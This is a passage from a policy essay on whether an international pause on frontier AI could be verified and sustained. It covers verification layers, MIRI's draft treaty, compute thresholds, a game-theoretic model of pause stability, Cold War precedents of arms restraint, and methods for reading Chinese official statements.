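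National intelligence agencies can already look for construction, chip purchases and secret projects without a rival's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and human sources. They will find it harder to see inside a known cluster. A government that discovers cheating may also be unable to prove it without exposing its source, so other countries may not believe the accusation.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal plans and intentions that hardware checks miss. Both methods are simple and have precedents, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An agreement would have to make it legal for engineers to report to foreign or international inspectors, and convince them that their own government would not punish them for it. An American who saw Washington cheating might also go to Congress or the newspapers, but a Chinese engineer has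 no comparable option. Beijing would therefore probably learn more from whistleblowers than Washington would.

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors and reruns of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and they found plausible solutions to all the problems they identified. But a state could probably circumvent the first three layers until research advances substantially, and although the other three will be available sooner, their effectiveness is uncertain. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation and the layers were independent, all six together would expose it 88 percent of the time and the last three 66 percent. The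 real figure for the last three would probably be lower, because a small, loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblowing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and keep it halted, possibly for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Existing models would stay in use.

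The draft bans training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban would cover a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 typically runs at 40 percent of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

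The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the treaty, and could add others. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but both countries would also gather their own intelligence, with the treaty's support. Together, the two countries would use sanctions or offers of security and access to AI infrastructure to bring in other states, and would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder, since better algorithms could make models more capable without larger training runs.

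Scher and colleagues list serious drawbacks to the treaty. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and the restrictions could help authoritarian governments, though the team thinks less than the present course would. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they see no political will to do so.

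The draft also requires more verification than the six layers are meant to provide. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but about 290 H100s could reach MIRI's upper threshold in 100 days, so inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

### Compute limits and better algorithms

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises a problem for compute limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic had earlier described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says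 that this threshold alone could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

MIRI's limit is 10^24 operations, a hundred times lower than 10^26, so it would still have stopped any of these models that exceeded it. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more and more capable models. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year for the same result, then after about four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken 10^26. MIRI's treaty relies on its research restrictions to prevent this, but inspectors can't verify those by counting, as they can with chips.

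Lower limits are also harder to verify. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 58,000 of Huawei's flagship chips, which are about half as powerful. That is roughly 4 percent of the chips Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make in 2026. A run of 10^24 would need about 580 Huawei chips, or one in 2,600 of that year's output. If inspectors failed to account for 1 percent of the output, the missing chips would be enough for the smaller run but not the larger one.

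In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems or act as an assistant. Kaplan replied that the later training can make a model much more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more of that later training, which could bring new safety risks.

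Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the next model's development they carry out. Those measures are closer to the danger, but outsiders could check them only with access to a company's internal systems. A rival government would much more readily let foreigners count its chips than test its best unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last was far ahead of its best public model.

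### How long an agreement can last

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this time changes during a pause. The leading country starts six months ahead. If it halts alone, its rival needs 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 percent of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

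(1/δ) ln(1 + δg/a),

where g is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that spreading ideas close each month, and a is the monthly progress from the rival's own research.

In a mutual pause neither country improves its models, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed therefore doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore starts at the same level but progresses faster. Gan's clock is the time such a programme would need to catch the frozen leader, which falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

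Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma in which a mutual pause is worth R = 2.5 to each government, racing alone T = 3.2, a mutual race P = 1.0 and pausing alone S = 0.6. With monitoring, a government that detects cheating in time restarts its own programme, which leaves the cheater with P instead of T. Cheating on a rival that complies then stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches

(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2,

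or about 32 percent. That is a low standard, because in this example a successful cheater gains much less than an unsuccessful one loses. A determined cheater would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that feared for its survival would want better odds.

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to find violations faster, and monitoring costs more. Neither government will pay more than it gains from the pause, which in this example limits monitoring to an average of 0.056 findings a month while someone is cheating. The required rate passes that limit at month 18.9. The last column of the table gives the follower's trust threshold with Gan's payoffs if both governments pay for as much monitoring as they are willing to.

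| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch the leader | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Follower's trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 36% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 45% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 60% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 92% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no level of trust is enough |

Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which moderate trust is enough at first. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to race despite the treaty gains nothing by pausing.

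The threat to restart also has to be believable. Let V be the value of the share of control that a government could expect to win by rejoining the race, K the extra cost of doing so, and Y the value it places on survival apart from control. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of catastrophe when one country races and when both do. A government that detects cheating will restart only if

(1 − p₂)V > K + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

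In Gan's example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the leader restarts. But in the scenario behind the model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses those risks, the leader would rather stay paused, so its rival could cheat without fear of a response and no amount of monitoring would deter it. The fear of catastrophe that makes governments want a pause can therefore also weaken the threat that protects it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

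These dates depend heavily on assumed values. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until at least month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The agreement stays workable until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same verified safety research, but only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart. A rival that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement with it would need cheaper monitoring before it could begin. Gan's costs also leave out the harm from exposed secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Including that harm would make agreements harder to reach and keep.

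### A five-year pause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much longer pause in its Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, AI is trained only in audited clusters, and research is open.

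The pause in Gan's main example would break down less than a third of the way through those five years. This is a warning about the design rather than a forecast, because Gan models a three-year pause that starts earlier, when AI has automated machine-learning engineering but does not yet match the best human experts. Gan also assumes that falling behind during the pause is itself a decisive loss. If all that mattered were reaching the final milestone first, the follower's cheating would not decide the outcome, because the leader would restart on schedule and still get there first.

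A five-year agreement could require faster detection each year, or let AI development restart sooner. In Gan's model, detection has to get faster only because computing power grows, so the agreement could instead freeze computing power. But a freeze would preserve the American advantage in chips, and Beijing would have little reason to accept that without compensation.

Plan A's openness about research adds another difficulty, because publishing better algorithms is safe only if everyone with enough chips to use them is under inspection. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's disclosure meant that unmonitored chips might already be enough to be dangerous, or soon would be. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, so the strongest may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Nesov guessed that matching one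 of the strongest would still take about that much, even with the latest algorithms. If so, large clusters are still worth monitoring.

The time to build better checks may also be short. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the AI Futures Project's version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They would use that year to set up something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty. An agreement made that quickly would have to rely at first on physical inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

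## How rivals read earlier offers of restraint

An agreement that initially relied on physical inspections, spies and whistleblowers would leave each government guessing about much of what the other was doing. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders had to make similar guesses about what it meant when the other side stopped doing something.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

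On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and asked for nothing in return. The secret order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (U.S. Department of State, 1969), limited American work to defence but allowed research into offensive germ warfare where that was needed to decide what defences to build. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters, and Nixon gave most of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main laboratory site, to cancer researchers.

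Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the version the superpowers then agreed on dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, a few months before the superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian agency. Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, says that by the late 1980s the programme involved more than 60,000 people to some degree and had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. Alibek was Biopreparat's second-in-command before defecting to the United States in 1992.

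Many people inside the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the Americans were lying. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek and Handelman (1999) recall in *Biohazard*. The Soviets noticed that a small army medical unit had started work at Fort Detrick, officially on defence, and that former weapons scientists had joined it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the old weapons buildings and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that former scientists from the secret laboratories all remembered compulsory KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing germ weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same.

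This is good evidence of what the staff were told, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership believed. The Soviet records of the decision are still closed, and the civilian scientists who talked had no access to high-level discussions. Alibek is also an imperfect witness. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that American officials still valued his account of the Soviet programme, but that other claims had raised doubts about his reliability, including his 2003 statement that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Biohazard* describes Soviet intercontinental missiles adapted to carry germs, but Leitenberg found no evidence that such warheads existed.

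American intelligence may have fed the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead the Soviets about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by mid-year. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff drew attention to the affair. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, was one of the channels for the false story, and asks whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever".

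Whether the deception changed anything is disputed, even between works by the same author. Leitenberg and Zilinskas published a long history of the Soviet programme in 2012. A summary of it, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes them calling the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. They also thought it might have led to the great expansion of anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on the absence of any mention of it in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Papers written at least fifteen years later are weak evidence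 of what leaders were thinking in 1971, so his conclusion depends mostly on the interviews. The two positions are also compatible, since a false report could have led to more anthrax work without being the reason for the programme.

There are many other explanations. The Soviet Union started its programme in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, but one weapon would get full support. His ally General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing germ weapons programme and had to defend it from officers who thought nuclear weapons had made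 it pointless. Military planners worried about the American lead in missiles and the size of China's population. They also expected to keep the programme secret.

Zilinskas thinks the supposed American programme helped Smirnov in this argument because doubters on the General Staff could not easily disprove it. Nixon's decision might have helped the doubters at first, since the Americans said they were giving up weapons of little military use. Distrust seems to have helped win support for a programme that its sponsors wanted for other reasons. The military case for it did not depend on an American programme. A weapon that no adversary knew about or could defend against was more valuable if the Americans really had stopped, so better proof of American honesty would not have removed the temptation to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

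Proof did eventually change some minds. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected the former American biological weapons sites. At Fort Detrick the visitors demanded to see a suspicious building and found a heap of powder that turned out to be road salt. One officer climbed on a laboratory bench and started removing ceiling tiles. At the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Alibek found dust on the floor, cracked insulation on the tanks and an abandoned notebook dated 1973, and decided that the Americans had told the truth about ending their program. His military colleagues still didn't believe it, and took each empty building as a sign that the Americans had hidden things well. One of them had already called the trip "eyewash", and another stopped the bus to climb a water tower. Alibek came to suspect that the most senior Soviet officials had known the truth all along.

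### The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the West did too. It had just completed a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so American officials treated the offer as propaganda. In August, with most of the American series done, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped. Britain also stopped. The halt rested on public statements, without a treaty or inspections.

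The pledges not to test nuclear weapons weakened over time. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, but said it would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government complained that France was testing on behalf of all the Western powers.

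Soviet negotiators regarded foreign inspectors as spies, while some American officials, especially in the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon, suspected that the Soviets were secretly testing nuclear weapons underground, where small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In the summer of 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to investigate. The panel concluded that secret tests were possible but found no evidence of any.

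While the panel was looking for secret tests, the Soviet Union was preparing to resume testing openly. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev scolded him publicly. The scientists had about seven weeks to prepare, while Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August, during the Berlin crisis, and tested on 1 September. More than fifty explosions followed in just over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons.

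American seismographs could not have given warning, because building bombs and preparing a test site do not shake the ground. The Soviets gained a head start without any known secret test. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but needed until late April 1962, nearly eight months, to begin a full series in the atmosphere. In a televised address in March 1962, Kennedy said the country now knew enough about secret preparations "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for an experiment that might never happen.

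His complaint was fair, but from January 1960 American scientists at Los Alamos had secretly carried out a few dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a bomb core released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of explosive. Eisenhower had approved them, reasoning that they were not weapons tests. The moratorium had no agreed definition that could settle whether they were, and the Soviets could reasonably have objected if they had known.

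Kennedy did offer another moratorium. In June 1963 he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. This time, both sides could detect a violation from outside with their own instruments. The treaty they concluded that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, for which they had never agreed on inspection. American leaders were still willing to accept restraint without inspectors, except where cheating was hard to detect.

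### Gorbachev's restraint

Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for less than five months when he announced that it would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times, although it did not join. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987.

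Reagan administration officials dismissed Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. They said the Soviets had rushed through a batch of tests just before it began and had broken the last moratorium in 1961. But they also said the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. On that view, a mutual halt was undesirable even if Gorbachev was sincere, so his persistence with the halt could do little to change their position.

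In July 1986 Gorbachev let American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk. Soviet governments had resisted this kind of access for decades. The seismologists came under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. With no Soviet tests to record, they measured background noise and distant earthquakes, which helped to show how small an explosion such stations could detect. The Reagan administration answered that a private project was no substitute for official verification. The House of Representatives was more impressed and voted in August to block money for most tests above one kiloton, but it gave way before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October.

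When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. Still, in 1988 the two governments let each other's specialists measure tests in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk, and in 1990 they included similar methods in new rules for checking compliance with two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. The seismologists did not persuade the US administration to stop testing, but they made it harder to argue that Moscow would never let foreign monitors in.

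On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, again without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove units that specialised in assault landings and river crossings. NATO planners feared these forces most because an army needs them to attack. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have lost a great deal by giving them up, so the cuts were a much more credible signal than a test halt that Gorbachev could reverse in weeks.

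Gorbachev's speech surprised Washington. On the same day, the CIA's head of Soviet analysis, Douglas MacEachin, told a closed Senate hearing that if his office had predicted anything like it, people would have demanded his dismissal. Reagan welcomed the cuts, but he was about to leave office. His successor, George H. W. Bush, ordered a review that took months. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and later wrote that he had feared Gorbachev was trying to lull the West while rebuilding Soviet strength.

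This is the best documented of the reversals, because many American officials have described in memoirs and declassified papers how they gradually changed their minds. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had already required the Soviets to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, with inspectors watching. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the first tanks left Hungary that April in front of journalists. Then Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. By the time he and Bush met at Malta in December, few people in the administration still thought the Soviet changes were all a trick.

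Western leaders would have been wrong to trust Gorbachev about everything, because his government was hiding a germ weapons programme. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Internal Soviet papers presented in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show what followed. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, but the defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to a meeting with his American counterpart with a prepared answer, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders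 and officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme, without success.

It is less clear how much Gorbachev knew, and when. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove he knew the programme was illegal and offensive. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role uncertain before May 1990, when he received a memo that left out so much that it misled him too. Either way, Gorbachev really was cutting tank divisions while his government lied about anthrax. A government could likewise keep its word about large training runs while hiding a military AI project, perhaps without telling its own leader everything.

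### Why some acts persuaded and others did not

The offers that failed to impress rivals had usually come when restraint was convenient. Khrushchev in 1958 and Gorbachev in 1985 stopped nuclear testing after finishing a batch of tests, and Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers considered impractical. Rivals noticed this and gave the offers less weight. They may have discounted Nixon's too heavily, because destroying an arsenal is a loss even for a government that doesn't much want it.

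States found it harder to prove that they had stopped an activity than that they had removed something. The Soviet colonels could always suspect that the work was continuing in another building. Nobody could deny that a tank division had left Hungary by train, but even then the Bush administration needed about a year, and a good deal of other evidence, to be persuaded.

Some people on both sides also benefited from distrust. Smirnov needed an American germ programme to justify his own, and American weapons laboratories had strong reasons to stress the danger of Soviet cheating. They may have been sincere, but leaders had to rely for evidence of a rival's restraint on intelligence services and ministries that would lose money or influence if that evidence was accepted. In an AI pause, Chinese and American laboratories and security agencies would be in the same position.

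### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments owned the bombs, the test sites and the germ-weapon plants, so Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme by ordering the Pentagon to close it. But companies own most frontier AI. Zilinskas describes a story that has circulated in Moscow since 1969, that the Americans closed their government laboratories but moved the forbidden work to universities and private firms. The story was false but hard to refute. A similar story about AI would be more plausible, because private firms already do the work. However, American companies publish accounts and employ people who talk to journalists, which Soviet institutes never did.

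Time also matters more in an AI pause than it did in these nuclear cases. The testing moratorium lasted 34 months, and more than three years passed between Gorbachev's first gesture and the troop cuts that began to change minds in Washington. Bombs improved slowly without tests, so neither side risked much by waiting. The pause in Gan's main example would break down well before three years, so reassurance that took as long as Gorbachev's would come too late.

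Tanks and bridging units have one main purpose, but AI, like biology, is dual-use. The US Army's biodefence unit at Fort Detrick looked to the Soviets like a disguised weapons programme. A rival could see safety research exempted from a pause the same way.

Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no such signal, and its owner can keep the finished model private. In this respect AI again resembles germ weapons, the case in which restraint failed worst. AI is easier to inspect in one way, because inspectors can count chips, whereas an anthrax factory can pass for a vaccine factory. But the preparations for the 1961 tests suggest that a pause could break down even if nobody carried out a forbidden run. A government could obey every rule while it stockpiled chips, designed algorithms on paper and waited for a crisis.

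These episodes are a poor guide to how often restraint works, because they are famous partly for their dramatic outcomes: a huge secret programme, the largest explosion in history and the end of the Cold War. Pauses that quietly held attract less attention. According to the public record up to 2025, the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since September 1992. Russia and China stopped their declared tests in the 1990s, although Washington has since accused both of very small ones. The record also omits cheating that nobody discovered. If Pasechnik and Alibek had not exposed the Soviet programme, historians might still count the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. The rivals in all these cases were Moscow and Washington, so the cases offer little direct evidence of how Beijing would read an American offer.

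## How a government's motives are inferred from words and actions

When Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", he may have feared AI that nobody can control. He may also have wanted China to help write the world's rules for AI, hoped that talk of caution would slow American laboratories while Chinese ones caught up, or wanted to reassure people at home that the Party controls the technology. He could have had all of these motives at once. American statements are also ambiguous. When Bessent said "We can't pause", he could have been making a forecast, opening a negotiation or calming investors.

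Beijing's interest in writing international rules is much older than its concern about AI. Swaine, in *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9*, finds the same themes in Chinese statements before and after the financial crisis, including a stronger United Nations, more influence for developing countries, and respect for state sovereignty. If a Chinese official warns about AI and then asks for United Nations rules that give developing countries a greater say, the request is weak evidence of fear, because officials would probably have asked for much the same thing about banking.

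### The ladder of authority

Chinese officials and media produce far more text than anyone can read, and most of it doesn't represent the leadership's views. Specialists decide what to take seriously mainly by who issued it. The former CIA analyst Alice Miller, in *Valedictory*, traces their method to the wartime study of Nazi propaganda. If a government controls its media, what they publish reflects political decisions, so a reader can infer the government's purpose from the text. Even a false report in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, is evidence of what the leadership wanted people to read.

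The method depends on noticing small changes. For years Chinese media always listed the "four modernizations" in the same order, with agriculture first and industry second. In February 1981 they put industry first and kept it there. Nobody explained the change, so analysts could tell that someone had made a decision but could only guess at the reason.

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, rank Chinese statements by the standing of whoever issues them. The Party's general secretary outranks an ordinary Politburo member, who outranks a minister. A statement in the name of the whole government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing. In *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a "commentator article", and most other articles do not represent the Party's official position.

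Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, its warnings came from increasingly high levels. Local officials protested about border incidents in July 1978, and the foreign ministry began issuing "strong protests" in late October. On 25 December, a *People's Daily* editorial told Vietnam not to complain later that it had not been clearly warned. In 1999, after Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", China's warnings again rose to the highest levels, but they dropped off in mid-September and China did not attack. High-level statements are therefore a more reliable guide to how seriously China takes a matter than to what it will do.

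Godwin and Miller studied threats of force, which a government wants its rival to understand, but a government may prefer to be vague about whether it would accept an AI pause. Their rule can still be extended to the texts that matter for AI, including some they did not rank.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by the general secretary | The line that other officials must follow | What the leader would give up for it |
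| Politburo readout (the official summary of a meeting) | A priority the top leaders have agreed on | Who disagreed, and how strongly |
| State Council (cabinet) document | What ministries and local governments must do | Whether they do it |
| Ministry statement | The ministry's position, and usually the government's | Whether that ministry decides AI policy |
| Article in the Party journal *Qiushi* | Current doctrine, with weight that depends on the author | Whether the doctrine will change policy |
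| *People's Daily* commentary | The Party's line, if the format is an editorial or commentator article; a hint of it, if the author uses an official pen name | Why the Party chose that line |
| Other state media | What editors think they may publish | What the leadership thinks |
| Adviser or scholar | Ideas that are open to discussion | Whether any leader shares them |
| Company executive | The company's plans and interests | What the government would accept |

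How the words reached the reader also matters. Godwin and Miller advise more caution with foreign media reports of a Chinese leader's remarks, because officials vet the remarks that Chinese media publish but not those reported abroad. Musk's story about warning officials in Beijing is even weaker evidence, because it concerns what he told them rather than what they believe.

Articles signed Zhong Sheng, a name that sounds like "voice of the Central" (the central leadership), appear to come from the international department of *People's Daily*. Swaine's *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* calls them quasi-authoritative because they convey an important organisation's view only indirectly. After the Obama administration announced in 2011 that it would pay more attention to Asia, Swaine found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative comments on the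 policy, and the official ones were mostly mild answers at press conferences. About a hundred lower-level pieces were generally more critical. Someone who read only those would have thought Beijing angrier than its officials chose to sound. But Swaine also thought the leaders probably sympathised with many of the criticisms, so mild official language does not prove that the leaders' views are mild.

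*Global Times*, a tabloid from the publishers of *People's Daily*, misleads many foreign readers. Miller considers it a commercial product that doesn't speak for its parent newspaper. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) mentions one woman's Twitter campaign to get people to ignore the tabloid. The CCTV post demanding that Washington first bind its own companies also ranks low on the ladder, although its editors probably didn't improvise on such a subject just before planned talks.

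Ministries have their own concerns. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, describes how China's Ministry of State Security posted a warning about spying through foreign consultancies while the premier was stressing the country's openness to foreign business. Either the two had failed to coordinate or the ministry was willing to contradict the premier in public. A warning about AI from this ministry would be less surprising, and therefore less informative, than one from a ministry that promotes industry. The language of a post can also hint at its audience. When the ministry defended its counter-espionage law on WeChat, it posted in English as well as Chinese for the first time, which Greitens takes as a possible sign of growing attention to foreign readers.

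Specialists disagree about how much advisers reveal. *Chinese scholarly perspectives on the US-promoted Indo-Pacific concept and strategy* argues that because scholars' drafts usually go through political review, the ideas that appear in print reflect the range of options before the leadership. Miller points out that many experts write in the hope of attracting leaders' attention, much as Americans write opinion pieces, and that their ideas may have no political influence until a leader adopts them. A Chinese scholar's article in favour of a pause would show little more than that the subject was not forbidden. Private conversations are no more reliable. In Miller's experience, contacts who claim to know what is going on in the leadership's compound don't, while those who decline to talk about it probably do.

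Leaders' debates seldom appear in public. Miller describes a parallel system of restricted publications in which officials and experts argue before a decision. The public media then announce and defend it. If the Politburo were seriously debating a pause, *People's Daily* might carry nothing about it.

### Words that change in translation

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Rengong zhineng anquan*, or "AI *anquan*", can refer to stopping a model from harming people, protecting it from hackers, or keeping banned political content out of its answers. Always translating it as "AI safety" can make a censorship rule sound like research on loss of control, while always using "AI security" can make that research sound like a censorship rule. The phrase *guojia anquan* also has two common translations. It appears in the Chinese names of both the Central National Security Commission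 and the Ministry of State Security, and Greitens notes that translators use both "national" and "state" security for Xi's main security doctrine.

*Shikong* means loss of control, but Chinese speakers also use it for a skidding car or an epidemic spreading too fast to contain. An official who warns of AI *shikong* may mean a system that resists its operators, which is the sense that matters most for a pause, or a technology spreading faster than regulators can keep up.

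*Zhineng baofa* can mean an intelligence explosion, but *baofa* is also the ordinary word for an eruption or a sudden surge, so the phrase may only describe a boom in AI products. The usual Chinese term for the technical idea is *zhineng baozha*, which uses the word for a bomb blast. A writer who uses *baofa* may still mean the technical idea, and readers have to judge from the surrounding sentences. If those mention machines improving themselves, "intelligence explosion" is probably the right translation.

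In April 2023 a Politburo readout called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can also refer to general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The readout could therefore mean that China's top leaders had endorsed the pursuit of human-level AI, or only that they had noticed ChatGPT.

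Translators can also leave things out. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article by Chen, the minister of state security, calls political security "the highest national security" in the Chinese text. The English version published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, omits that clause. Little is lost here, because the translation still gives political security the utmost priority, but an analyst counting uses of the stronger phrase in the translation would miss this one.

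### How leaders and intelligence services read a rival

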